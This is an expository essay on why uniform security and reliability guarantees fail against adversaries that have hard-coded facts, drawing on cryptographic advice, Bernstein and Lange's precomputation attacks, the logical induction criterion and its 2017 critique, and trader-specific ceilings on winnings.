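# Guarantees against adversaries who have memorised hard facts: why uniform ones fail and what evaluators can still promise

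## What a uniform guarantee promises and how a memorised fact breaks it

An evaluator is anyone who runs a check and then states how far other people can rely on it. Examiners, cipher designers, statisticians who guard a held-out data set and laboratories that test AI models are all evaluators. An adversary is any person or program trying to make the check fail. Evaluators often promise that, after a certain amount of testing, nobody can beat the check. Taken literally, "nobody" covers every possible program, including one that already contains the fact that must stay unknown for the check to work. Such programs defeat sweeping promises in markets, learning theory and cryptography. Several weaker promises survive them, and the difference between the strong promises and the weak ones starts with the order of two phrases.

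### The order of two phrases

Write p(A, s) for the chance that adversary A beats the check at time s, and ε for the largest chance the evaluator will tolerate. Time can mean days, rounds of testing or the number of examples seen so far. A uniform guarantee then reads:

*There is a time t such that for every adversary A, p(A, s) ≤ ε whenever s ≥ t.* In symbols, this is ∃t ∀A ∀s ≥ t, p(A, s) ≤ ε.

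A pointwise guarantee has the same ingredients in another order:

For every adversary A, there is a time t such that p(A, s) ≤ ε for all s ≥ t.

Under the first promise, the evaluator names t before the adversary chooses a strategy, so the adversary can take t into account. Under the second, the adversary commits first, and t may depend on the adversary. This order can determine whether a claim is true. For every whole number there is a larger one, but no single whole number is larger than all the others.

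A uniform guarantee implies the pointwise one, since a starting time t that works for all adversaries works for each of them. The reverse holds when the class of adversaries is finite, because the evaluator can take the latest of their starting times. But there are infinitely many programs, and an infinite set of starting times may have no latest one.

A pointwise guarantee can be nearly worthless in practice. In *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, an online discussion of a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, one critic compared two ways to find where a function equals zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the function and, under the right conditions, converges on the answer. Trying every fraction in an arbitrary order also gets as close as anyone likes eventually, but too slowly to be useful. A defender of the method replied that its convergence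 "neither should nor can be uniform" because if two hypotheses first disagree at some very late moment, nothing can tell them apart before then. A pointwise guarantee gives no deadline for convergence, and in many settings no single deadline could hold for every case.

### The ten-digit code

Suppose an exam's only question is to state a ten-digit code that the examiner fixed last year. The candidates are programs, and each gets one answer. There are ten billion possible codes, so there are ten billion one-line programs of the form "print this code", and one of them is certain to pass. So no upper limit below 1 on the chance of passing holds for every program. This is true even if a machine picked the code and nobody has seen it, because the right program exists whether or not anyone can identify it.

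Now suppose instead that the candidates hand in their programs before the examiner draws the code, with all ten billion codes equally likely. If a given program prints the code c with probability q(c), its chance of a match is the sum of q(c) × 10⁻¹⁰ over all codes. The values q(c) add up to at most 1, so this chance is at most 10⁻¹⁰. The same bound holds for every program, however fast it runs and however much its author has stored in it.

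Both results depend on the order of "for every code" and "there is a program". For every code there is a program that passes, so an exam with a fixed code can't guarantee that every adversary will fail. But no single program passes for every code, so an adversary can't be sure of passing if the examiner draws the code after the program is chosen.

The same game has a pointwise guarantee if the exam runs daily and the examiner admits only finite lists. The examiner fixes an endless sequence of codes, one per day. Each list prints its first entry on day 1, its second on day 2, and nothing once it runs out. A list with k entries fails every day after day k, so the pointwise guarantee holds with t = k + 1. The uniform guarantee fails for every t, because the list of the first t codes still passes on day t.

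Capping the lists at 10,000 digits restores the uniform guarantee, but the guarantee then depends on an assumption about size. No list reaches past day 1,000, so t = 1,001 works for all of them. If the examiner instead admits programs that can calculate, and the codes come from a short formula, one program may pass every day forever, in which case even the pointwise guarantee is false.

### What makes a fact hard

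The code breaks the guarantee because it is a hard fact, meaning one that takes a lot of work to find but little to store and use. If the only way to test a guess is to submit it, and each submission takes a second, trying all ten billion codes would take about 317 years. Storing the right code takes only ten digits, or 34 bits, and a computer can print it almost instantly. A programmer who writes such a fact into a program in advance has hard-coded it.

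Limits on computing time therefore don't stop this adversary. A one-second limit on each program stops those that would have to search for the code, but not the one-line program that already contains it. The limit applies only to work done during the exam, and any search that produced the one-line program took place earlier.

Cryptographers call hard-coded information advice and measure it in bits. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation*, a set of course notes on cryptography, gives the usual definition, in which a program with a time limit receives one extra string for each input length and uses the same string for all inputs of that length. The string's length may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length, but nothing restricts what the string contains or how anyone obtained it.

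Advice can let an adversary solve problems that no program could solve without it, even with unlimited time. One example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose we number these questions and write question n as a row of n ones. Each input length then has one question, so one bit of advice per length, yes or no, answers them all. The adversary only has to read the bit for its input's length.

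Short advice makes only some problems easy. The trick works because there is a single question for each length, whereas most problems have 2ⁿ inputs of length n, too many for a short string to list. The course notes also cite a theorem of Karp and Lipton, which shows that if short advice were enough to solve all the problems whose solutions are quick to verify, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse. Most researchers think it does not. A check that relies on one or a few secrets is much more vulnerable to hard-coding than one that draws on a vast supply.

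Complexity theorists call an adversary without advice "uniform" and one with advice "non-uniform", and *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) lists several other uses of the word. From here on, "uniform" describes only guarantees. Using it for adversaries too would be confusing, because a uniform guarantee is the kind that must cover non-uniform adversaries.

If a time limit misses stored facts, the natural repair is to count storage too. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway's analysis of message authentication at first counted only an attack's running time, and a later version added the length of the attacking program. This rules out the crudest attack on the AES-128 cipher, which looks up the key in a sorted table covering all 2¹²⁸ keys. But Bernstein and Lange showed, on standard assumptions, that subtler tables still work. Their attack on AES-128 uses 2⁴³ tables of size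 2⁴³ each and finds the key with high probability. Its running time and length total around 2⁸⁶, about four trillion times less than the conventional figure of 2¹²⁸. Preparing the tables takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, so AES users have nothing to worry about. But the definition of security doesn't count that preparation, so by that definition the cipher is much weaker than anyone believes.

### A program that exists and a program that someone has

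An attack can exist even though nobody is able to carry it out. Hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, are the clearest example. Since there are more messages than short strings, some two messages must share an output, which is called a collision. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) observes that a short, fast program with a collision "hardwired in" therefore always exists. People who call a hash function collision resistant must therefore mean only that no efficient collision-finding program is "known to man". *A footnote on collision-resistance*, a post on a cryptography blog, likewise says of SHA-512, a widely used hash function, that no human being knows the program, as far as anyone can tell.

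Human ignorance is hard to formalise, so Rogaway proposed leaving it undefined and changing what the theorems claim. The usual theorem has the form "if an effective attack on this protocol exists, then an effective collision finder exists". For a single fixed hash function, an effective collision finder always exists, so the theorem is empty. Rogaway's version is "if you know an effective attack, then you know an effective collision finder", supported by an explicit recipe for turning the attack into the collision finder. A stronger version requires only that the attacker possess an effective means of attack, such as a sealed device or a brain, without necessarily understanding how it works.

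Bernstein and Lange objected that "explicit" is hard to define precisely. A proof could list every candidate pair of messages with a program that prints it, and one of those programs would be a working collision finder. In terms of the exam, someone who owns all ten billion one-line programs has the one that passes but is no closer to passing, so having the program has to mean being able to pick it out.

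Bernstein and Lange propose counting an adversary A only if some small program B can print A with limited computation. This excludes the AES tables because, as far as Bernstein and Lange know, any program much smaller than the tables needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to produce them. It does not exclude an adversary that has memorised a short secret, such as a ten-digit code, because B can contain any secret that fits within its size limit. Bernstein and Lange accept this and make no claim for hash outputs as short as 512 bits. They expect the definition to become meaningful at around a megabyte.

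A cautious evaluator might count every adversary that exists, including those no one can find. *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* presents the MIT-style argument for doing so, which is that a proof against stronger adversaries is a better proof and that advice represents real preparation done in advance.

In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret over an open line, and the secret is protected because the calculation they use is hard to reverse. Where many systems used the same prime number in that calculation, attackers could do most of the computation for that prime once and then break individual exchanges quickly.

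Preparation is not always as worthwhile as this. Bernstein and Lange calculated that, for a standard elliptic curve, 2¹⁷⁰ steps of preparation bring each later attack down to 2⁸⁵ steps. Even spread over 2⁴⁰ targets, about a trillion, the preparation comes to 2¹³⁰ steps per target. They also deny that ignoring this work is the safe choice. A system whose best attack takes 2⁶⁰ steps to run and 2³⁰⁰ to find is safer than one whose best attack takes 2⁷⁰ steps to run and no effort to find, but counting only running time ranks them the other way round. The exam has a cruder version of the same defect, since its worst-case pass rate is 1 whether the code is locked in a safe or pinned to the door. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) called it "unnatural and undesirable" for security arguments meant for practice to give adversaries advice without counting the work of finding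 it.

Much of this disagreement is about what evidence supports the promise. For the code that the examiner draws late, there is a proof, and it covers every existing program with no extra work. Most ciphers have no such proof. People trust them because capable attackers have tried for years to break them and failed. Those failures are evidence only about attacks that people could have found, so they don't justify a promise about every program that exists.

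How hard a fact is to find also depends on who already has it. Nobody is known to have the AES tables, but the exam code may be in the examiner's drawer, and a candidate who has seen it there needed only a glance, however much work a search would have taken.

### The order of work

Anyone writing or judging a promise of this kind should first state it in full, with the class of adversaries, the tolerated chance ε and the two phrases in their actual order. For example, "Nobody can pass this exam" becomes "for every program, the chance of passing is at most ε", which is precise enough to try to refute.

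The evaluator next looks for a fact that would make the check trivial for a program that contained it in advance, and asks how long that fact is and who already knows it. If a short one exists and the class includes programs that contain it, the guarantee is false as written, and further testing will not make it true.

The evaluator then picks a weaker promise that the fact does not break. For the exam, that could be a bound on programs fixed before the draw, a bound on lists below a certain length, or a claim about candidates who have never had access to the code. Each rests on an assumption that the promise should state. The first requires that nobody could predict the draw and that nobody altered the programs afterwards. The second requires the examiner to enforce the length limit, and the third depends on how securely the code was kept.

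## Testing a promise: the trader who knows one theorem

In a betting market the adversary is a trader whose success is measured in money, so it is easy to check whether a promise about that success holds. The oldest such promise is that if a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability, no bookie can arrange bets that are certain to take that person's money.

### The bookie who has done the calculation

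Suppose someone will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads for 60 cents, and will trade a tails ticket at the same price. A bookie can sell this person one of each for $1.20 and will owe $1 however the coin lands. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, which here require the two prices to add up to $1.

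The promise holds for coins. Suppose the ticket instead pays $1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly price the ticket at 10 cents. A bookie who has calculated it buys the ticket if the digit is a 7 and sells it otherwise, and profits without risk because the digit is the same in every possible world. By de Finetti's definition, this single bet is already a Dutch book.

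To run a Dutch book, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so only a reasoner who knows every logical truth is safe from every bookie. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits this point to Eells (1990). The laws of probability also require such knowledge. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and every theorem of arithmetic follows from "1 + 1 = 2" together with the axioms. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

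### Prices on sentences

Hacking and Eells had both asked for a weaker test that a reasoner with limited time could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting the bookies.

In this setup, the reasoner runs a market in sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price.

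A second program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of established sentences. On day n it might publish every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to assign good prices to sentences before they appear on the list.

A trader is a program that writes an order for each day, such as "buy three shares of this sentence and sell two of that one". The order can depend on prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write the order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Like the time limit in the exam, this doesn't limit how much the programmer can write into the trader beforehand.

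Orders must also vary continuously with prices, so that a tiny price change produces only a small change in the order. Without this rule, some sentences would have no workable price. One example is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. A trader allowed to switch abruptly would want to trade at every price. A trader whose orders vary continuously, and who buys at one price and sells at a higher one, must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that in their market the price of this sentence on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

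Many shares stay unsettled for a long time, so the trader's holdings need a value in the meantime. They get one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list published so far. A trader wins, or exploits the market, if these values, taken over all days and all such labellings, are bounded below but not above. This means the trader can lose only a limited amount, while its possible winnings have no limit.

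Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process publishes the sentence on day t, the trader might lose everything it has spent, at most 50 cents times t. From then on, each share is worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process publishes "A or B", the twenty shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

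A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders and combines them into one, with the k-th trader joining on day k. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist.

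### Why the criterion is pointwise

The criterion requires that every efficiently computable trader whose losses are limited has a ceiling that its winnings never pass. The ceiling can depend on the trader, so there may be no single ceiling high enough for all of them.

This gives a pointwise guarantee with a starting day. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows, and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the sentence "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program to the end proves it. Now take a trader that checks the n-th sentence on day n. Whenever the price is below 90 cents, it buys one share, waits until the deductive process has proved the sentence, and then starts looking again. It never has more than $1 at risk, and each purchase eventually earns at least 10 cents. Infinitely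 many purchases would therefore exploit the market. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the trader buys only finitely many times, and from some day on the price of the n-th sentence on day n is always at least 90 cents.

After the last bargain, the trader never again finds a sentence below 90 cents when it looks. A somewhat more careful argument shows that from some day N onwards, the n-th sentence costs at least 90 cents on day n, which could be centuries before anyone finishes running the program on input n. Results like this make logical induction attractive. But the proof gives no value for N. It shows that the bargains run out, whether the last one comes on day 10 or on day 10¹⁰⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such prices as correct "in a timely manner", and point out that the definition doesn't limit how large N can be.

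"Logical Induction" also proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, suppose every price is set to zero on the 23rd day. A trader who knows one theorem could then get any number of $1 shares for free, and the market would still satisfy the criterion. It would also satisfy the criterion if its prices were nonsense for the first million days.

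### The uniform promise

Someone who has to rely on such a market will want more than this. A natural request is that mistakes become small for everyone after a while:

*For every ε > 0 there is a day after which no trader can multiply its wealth by more than 1 + ε.*

This is a uniform guarantee, since the day comes before the trader. It is false, and one hard-coded bit is enough to show it.

The market is a fixed program, so its price on day n is already determined, as is the truth of the earlier sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". One trader buys this sentence on day n, another sells it, and neither trades on any other day. If the sentence is true, its price is below 50 cents, and the buyer gets $1 per share, more than twice what it paid. If the sentence is false, its price is at least 50 cents. The seller receives that price and needs to set aside at most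 50 cents of its own money per share to cover a possible $1 payout. It never has to make that payout, so it at least doubles its money. Whichever day the evaluator names, one of the two traders for a later day n breaks the promise for every ε below 1.

Even if an evaluator promises only that no trader will multiply its wealth by more than 100, a trader that has memorised enough sentences can exceed that limit.

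For a fixed number k, we write k sentences for each day n. The i-th sentence is "on day n, sentence i has the lowest price of these k sentences", with ties going to the lowest index. These sentences can refer to their own prices because the diagonal lemma, which is used to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, supplies sentences that describe themselves. Writing them down takes little time, because each one only has to include the text of the market's program, not the result of running it.

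Exactly one of the k sentences is true. The k prices on day n are definite numbers, so there is a lowest price, and the tie rule picks one sentence that has it. By construction, that sentence is the true one. The axioms can prove that exactly one sentence is true, since a proof can replay the market's whole calculation for day n.

The next step uses a theorem from *Logical Induction*. If k sentences are efficiently written down for each day, and it is provable that exactly one of them is true, then the total of their prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep profiting forever, which a logical inductor rules out. Whenever the total rose noticeably above $1, the trader could sell one share of each sentence and later pay out exactly $1 on the set. Whenever it fell noticeably below $1, the trader could buy the set.

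The cheapest of k prices is never more than their average. If the prices on day n add up to at most 1 + η dollars, for some small number η, the true sentence costs at most (1 + η)/k. A trader with the right index hard-coded buys that sentence, later collects $1 a share, and multiplies its stake by at least k/(1 + η).

Suppose k = 1,000. Once the total stays below $1.01, the true sentence costs at most 0.101 cents. A trader whose program is only "on day n, buy 990 shares of sentence 417", with the right number in place of 417, spends less than $1 and ends with $990. Whatever day t the evaluator names, some trader multiplies its money by at least 990 on each later day when the total is below $1.01. Since k could have been a million or a billion, the evaluator can't promise any fixed limit on how much traders multiply their money after day t.

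Storing the index of one sentence in a thousand takes ten bits, so ten bits can make a difference of a factor of about 1,000, and twenty bits a factor of about a million. For each day, one of the thousand one-line traders is certain to win, as with the ten-digit code.

### Could the market defend itself?

Raising the price of the winning sentence doesn't protect the market, because once that price passes another's, a different sentence becomes the cheapest and is therefore the true one. The best the market can do is keep all thousand prices so close to a tenth of a cent that efficient traders can't tell them apart. A trader whose orders must vary continuously can't act on the tiny price differences that then determine the winner, but a trader that has the winner's index stored doesn't need to look at the prices.

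The trader also doesn't change the fact it relies on, because the market's program is fixed before anyone picks out the winning trader. If that program already accounts for every trader on a list, as the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does, then all thousand one-line traders are on the list and the prices already reflect whatever influence they have, so picking out the winner afterwards doesn't change the prices.

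The winning trader doesn't exploit the market either. It makes one trade, wins less than $1,000 and stops, so its winnings are bounded. To exploit the market this way, it would need to know the winning index on infinitely many days. No finite table could hold them all, and the criterion implies that no efficiently computable trader can work them out reliably. The market meets the criterion but still breaks the uniform promise, just as every finite list in the daily exam eventually fails but some list passes on any given day.

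The proof also works without self-reference, using the digit of π whose position is the Ackermann function of n and n, for each n. This function grows so fast that its values soon exceed anything a computer could count to. If no efficient method predicts these digits, a logical inductor eventually prices "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. A trader with one digit hard-coded then multiplies its stake by about ten, and one with three successive digits by about a thousand. Nobody has proved that these digits are hard to predict, but the version with self-referential sentences about prices doesn't need that assumption.

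Reversing the order of the phrases would not be enough to make this promise true. A trader could repeatedly spend half its money on an unpredictable sentence priced near 50 cents, waiting for each to settle before buying the next. Each correct guess multiplies its wealth by about 1.5, and correct guesses keep coming, so there is no day after which it stops multiplying its wealth by 1.4. It still goes broke in the long run, because a wrong guess halves its money, and a win and a loss together leave it with about three quarters of what it had. The criterion limits each trader's accumulated winnings, so a correct pointwise promise has to be about those.

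### A waiting time that nobody can compute

Every sentence's price in a logical inductor converges to a limit, which is $1 for theorems and $0 for sentences that the axioms refute. An evaluator who gives up on a single deadline for everyone might ask for a weaker guarantee, with a separate deadline for each sentence. Perhaps a program could take any sentence and return a day by which its price will be close to its limit.

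No such program exists. Suppose one did, and that a sentence's price always stayed within 25 cents of its limit after the day the program returned for it. We could run the market to the following day and put the sentence in a set S if its price was above 50 cents. S would contain every theorem, since theorems would be priced at 75 cents or more, and no refutable sentence, since those would be priced at 25 cents or less. A computer could decide whether any given sentence belongs to S.

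But if the axioms are consistent and strong enough to describe computations, no computable set S can contain every provable sentence and no refutable one. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence σ that is provably equivalent to "σ is not in S". If σ is in S, the axioms prove that it is, since a proof can follow the computation step by step. They therefore refute σ, so S contains a refutable sentence. If σ is not in S, the axioms prove that too, and therefore prove σ, so S is missing a provable sentence. Both cases contradict what we assumed about S, so the program that returned the waiting times can't exist.

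Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the waiting time only has to be right for theorems. Suppose a program took a theorem and a margin, and returned a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then run two searches side by side on any sentence. One looks for a proof of the sentence. The other looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program returns for that margin, on which the price is further than the margin from $1. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second succeeds, because in a logical inductor the price of an unprovable sentence settles strictly below $1. The searches would therefore decide whether any sentence is provable, which no program can do for axioms of this strength.

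This failure is separate from the failure of the uniform promise. Traders with hard-coded facts rule out a single deadline that holds for every trader. The second argument rules out a general method for calculating deadlines, even if the deadline may vary with the sentence. For any single sentence, there is still a one-line program that prints a correct waiting time.

### The dispute of 2017

The online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* was largely about how much these limits matter. The critic who had compared the criterion to finding a root by trying every fraction was Rob, who posted as IAFF User 240. His central claim was that the criterion is too weak, which is a separate complaint from impracticality. The criterion depends on whether a trader can make an infinite profit, but not on how quickly the market "plugs the hole" that the trader was using. We therefore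 learn nothing about a market's behaviour at any finite time from knowing that it is a logical inductor.

He pointed out that on any day only finitely many traders have joined such a market, and the rest have had no effect on prices. Someone who cares about a particular trader because it would correct a certain kind of mistake can't tell from the criterion whether that trader has joined yet. Rob then imagined that the algorithm stopped adding traders after some enormous number. Every guarantee in the paper would lapse, but nobody alive would ever see a different price. He took this to mean that the guarantees had little to do with whether the method works.

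A defender whom Rob addresses as Vadim replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run, and that the paper was an existence proof rather than a practical method. Vadim, who also argued that convergence can't be uniform, added that human brains face the same limit, because people take longer to notice a complex pattern than a simple one. In the thought experiment, a market that stopped adding traders would keep its guarantees against those already included, and many of the paper's results need only one trader for each pattern. Rob answered that the theorems cover infinitely many patterns, while the shortened market would cover only finitely many.

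Another commenter accepted that the criterion is pointwise and thought nobody could ask for more. A single efficient trader can search for proofs in many ways and check a growing number of logical relations and statistical patterns, so a market that holds up against even a few such traders has fairly accurate prices. A uniform promise would be far too much to ask, because a trader can have any number of hard facts written into it. This commenter suggested capping each trader's winnings at an amount that depends on the trader.

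Rob found the point about uniformity interesting but drew the opposite conclusion from it. The paper had introduced the efficiently computable trader itself, rather than proving new theorems about an established idea, so the concept was open to criticism. If a framework yields only a guarantee that is too weak, and the obvious stronger one is unattainable within it, perhaps it is the wrong framework.

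Another participant pointed out that the waiting time is uncomputable. A slow algorithm can still be encouraging if it might be made faster, but here no computable running time guarantees accurate prices for every sentence. Vadim answered that he cared more about forecasting than formal logic. Someone else objected that the lack of a deadline matters even more in forecasting.

Both sides were right about the mathematics. Rob's claim about finite times follows from the theorem about changing finitely many days, since a market that meets the criterion still meets it if a million days of its prices are replaced with nonsense. But a particular algorithm can have better properties than the criterion requires. Garrabrant and colleagues had described their own algorithm as impractical, with poor bounds on how fast its prices converge. The replies were right that the uniform promise can't be kept.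 The one-bit trader argument doesn't depend on any property of logical inductors and works on any day against any market whose prices come from a fixed program, so a better pricing rule would not help.

The remaining options are to change the class of traders or the form of the promise, and Rob and Vadim disagreed about these less than it seemed. Traders join the market in an arbitrary order, which Rob contrasted with structural risk minimisation, a statistical method that considers simple classes of models before complicated ones. He thought that results for a well-chosen order would be much more informative about how such a market performs in practice. Vadim agreed that the order matters and proposed giving more weight to traders with shorter programs. A trader that needs a long table of stored answers would then start with very little money.

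## Capping what each trader can win

A limit on winnings can hold even against traders who have memorised hard facts, if the limit depends on the trader. Suppose a closed group of players starts with $1,024 between them and bets only among themselves. A player who starts with $1 can end with at most $1,024, whatever that player has memorised, because there is no other money to win. A player who starts with $512 can at most double it. These limits hold on every day of play, and anyone who knows the starting stakes can work them out before the first bet. They don't determine when a player will win, and someone who knows one useful fact that the others don't might take most of the pot on the first day.

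In symbols, the guarantee is ∃f ∀A ∀s, winnings of A up to time s ≤ f(A). As in a uniform guarantee, the evaluator publishes the rule f before any trader appears, but the ceiling it sets depends on the trader. The logical induction criterion requires only that each trader has some ceiling. The construction of the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built to meet the criterion also gives a specific number for each trader's ceiling.

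### The ceiling for trader k

Trader k is the k-th entry on the algorithm's list, which pairs every program with every possible time limit. The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and a subroutine keeps each copy within its budget. Suppose a copy with a $5 budget has already lost $3 under some labelling of the sentences that is still possible, and its next trade would lose another $4 under that labelling. The subroutine halves the trade, so that the copy can lose only its remaining $2. If the trader's own orders would have used up the whole budget, the copy stops trading for good. If the trader's losses never reach b dollars, the copy with a budget of b dollars trades exactly as the trader would without the subroutine.

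The algorithm then adds all the copies into one combined trader, multiplying the orders of the copy with place k and budget b by a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights add up to 1. At ideal prices, the combined trader would buy shares only at $1 and sell them only at $0, so it couldn't profit under any labelling. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to the ideal ones that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The limit is 50 cents on day 1 and 25 cents on day 2, and the total stays below $1 however many days pass.

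The combined trader's gain is the weighted sum of the copies' gains, so one copy can win a lot only if the others lose. But they can't lose much. A copy with place j and budget c loses at most c dollars, which contributes at most c × 2⁻ʲ⁻ᶜ to the weighted sum. Adding this up over all places and budgets gives (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …), which is 1 × 2 = 2. The copy with place k and budget b therefore satisfies

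2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ × (its gain) ≤ 1 + 2 = 3,

and its gain is at most 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For the trader in tenth place with a budget of $1, the ceiling is 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144. It doubles with each further place on the list and with each extra dollar of budget.

The traders also can't all reach their ceilings. Since the weights add up to 1, we can treat them as probabilities and draw one copy at random. Its expected gain is the combined trader's gain, which is always less than $1.

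A ceiling on winnings also limits how often the market can make a given kind of mistake. Learning theorists call such a limit a mistake bound. The trader that buys theorems one at a time for less than 90 cents needs a budget of only $1 and gains more than 10 cents on each purchase. In tenth place it can make fewer than 61,440 purchases, whereas the criterion alone guarantees only that the number is finite. But if each proof takes a century to appear, that many purchases would take about six million years, so the ceiling provides no useful deadline.

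The ceiling is a property of this algorithm, and other logical inductors may not have it. In the market whose prices are all zero on the 23rd day, a trader in tenth place could get 10,000 shares of a theorem for free and later collect $10,000, well over its ceiling of $6,144.

Trader k joins only on day k, so the ceiling covers only what it wins from that day on. A program that makes a single bet on an early day may make it before joining, and then the ceiling doesn't limit its winnings at all.

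### A general inequality

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) adapted the construction to forecasts of future observations. Kosoy, the defender who had proposed giving more weight to traders with shorter programs, also stated a more general form of the ceiling in the 2017 discussion.

Let ξ(k) be the weight of trader k and ζ(c) the weight of budget c, with each set of weights adding up to 1. If trader k's possible losses have stayed below b up to some time m, then at every time up to m

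winnings of trader k ≤ (average budget) / (ξ(k) × total weight of budgets above b).

The average budget is the sum of c × ζ(c) over all c. It appears because the other traders can together lose that much. The denominator is the combined weight of the copies of trader k with budgets above b, which all trade exactly as trader k does.

With weights that halve at each step, the average budget is $2. For the trader in tenth place with b = 1, the denominator is 2⁻¹⁰ × 1/2, so the ceiling is $4,096. Kosoy assumed exact prices, at which the combined trader gains nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues needed prices that a computer could find by searching, so they allowed the combined trader to gain up to $1 in total. This raises every ceiling by half, in this case to $6,144.

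Kosoy also pointed out that limiting the size of each trader's bets closes the gap at the start, because the combined trader can then include every trader from the first day.

### What ten memorised bits must be allowed to earn

No choice of weights gives every trader the same ceiling, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. A better algorithm wouldn't avoid this, because the thousand-sentence example that ruled out the uniform guarantee also shows that some ceilings must be high.

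The winner among the thousand one-line traders turns less than $1 into $990, so the ceiling on its winnings must be at least $989. If we write the sentence numbers as 000 to 999, the thousand programs are equally long, so a ceiling that depends only on a program's length must be at least $989 for all of them, although 999 lose their stakes.

The ten bits that store a sentence's number must therefore raise the ceiling to around a thousand times the stake. If there are 2ⁿ sentences instead of a thousand, storing the number takes n bits, and those bits must raise the ceiling to nearly 2ⁿ times the stake.

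Weighting traders by program length produces ceilings that grow at this rate. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, and no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1. Adding ten bits to a program divides its weight by 1,024 and multiplies its ceiling by 1,024. So as a trader memorises more facts, its ceiling rises about as slowly as any valid ceiling could.

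Weights that halve with each place on the list give much higher ceilings than weights based on program length, even if the list runs from short programs to long ones. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so a typical one is around place 10³⁰ and has a ceiling of roughly 2 to the power 10³⁰. Weighting by length gives the same program a ceiling of about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars if its budget is $1, which is still enormous but can be written out in full.

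The weights in Kosoy's paper fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k² for the k-th trader, with budgets weighted by 1/c³. For b = 1, the general inequality gives ceilings of about $1,339 for the tenth trader and $13.4 million for the thousandth. With halving weights, the thousandth trader's ceiling has 302 digits. But Kosoy's weights raise the first trader's ceiling from $8 to about $13.

### The choice of order

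All these ceilings depend on the order in which traders are listed, which somebody has to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues allowed any computable list that contains every efficient trader, and noted that their algorithm's running time depends heavily on the list. Rob, the critic in the 2017 discussion, objected that results which hold for every order must also hold for one that fills the early places with nonsense. If a million useless traders are put ahead of the tenth trader, its ceiling rises by a factor of about ten billion under the 1/k² weights and by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ under the halving ones.

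Kosoy answered that the same is true of Bayesian statistics, where a hypothesis with a low prior probability takes longer to win out. The order reflects what the evaluator expects to matter, and someone who knows the field can choose a better one. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means conceding Rob's point about the guarantee. An evaluator who quotes a ceiling has to publish the order too, and a reader who thinks the order is foolish has little reason to be reassured by the ceiling.

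Program length is less arbitrary, but it depends on the programming language. If a translator from one language to another takes 200 bits, a trader's ceiling can differ by a factor of 2²⁰⁰ between the two languages. Time limits also complicate the comparison, because translation slows programs down. Kosoy said in the discussion that it was unclear whether markets built on different languages would behave similarly.

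Length weights also do little to restrain an adversary with one short secret. The ten-digit exam code takes 34 bits, so a program that contains it is allowed to multiply its stake by a factor about 17 billion times as large as one that doesn't. Length weights are much better at limiting traders that exploit a simple pattern repeatedly, since the program stays short however many times it trades.

### Markets with real money

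The operator of a real betting market can limit its losses by raising the price as people buy, even though it can't look up its customers' programs or measure what they have memorised.

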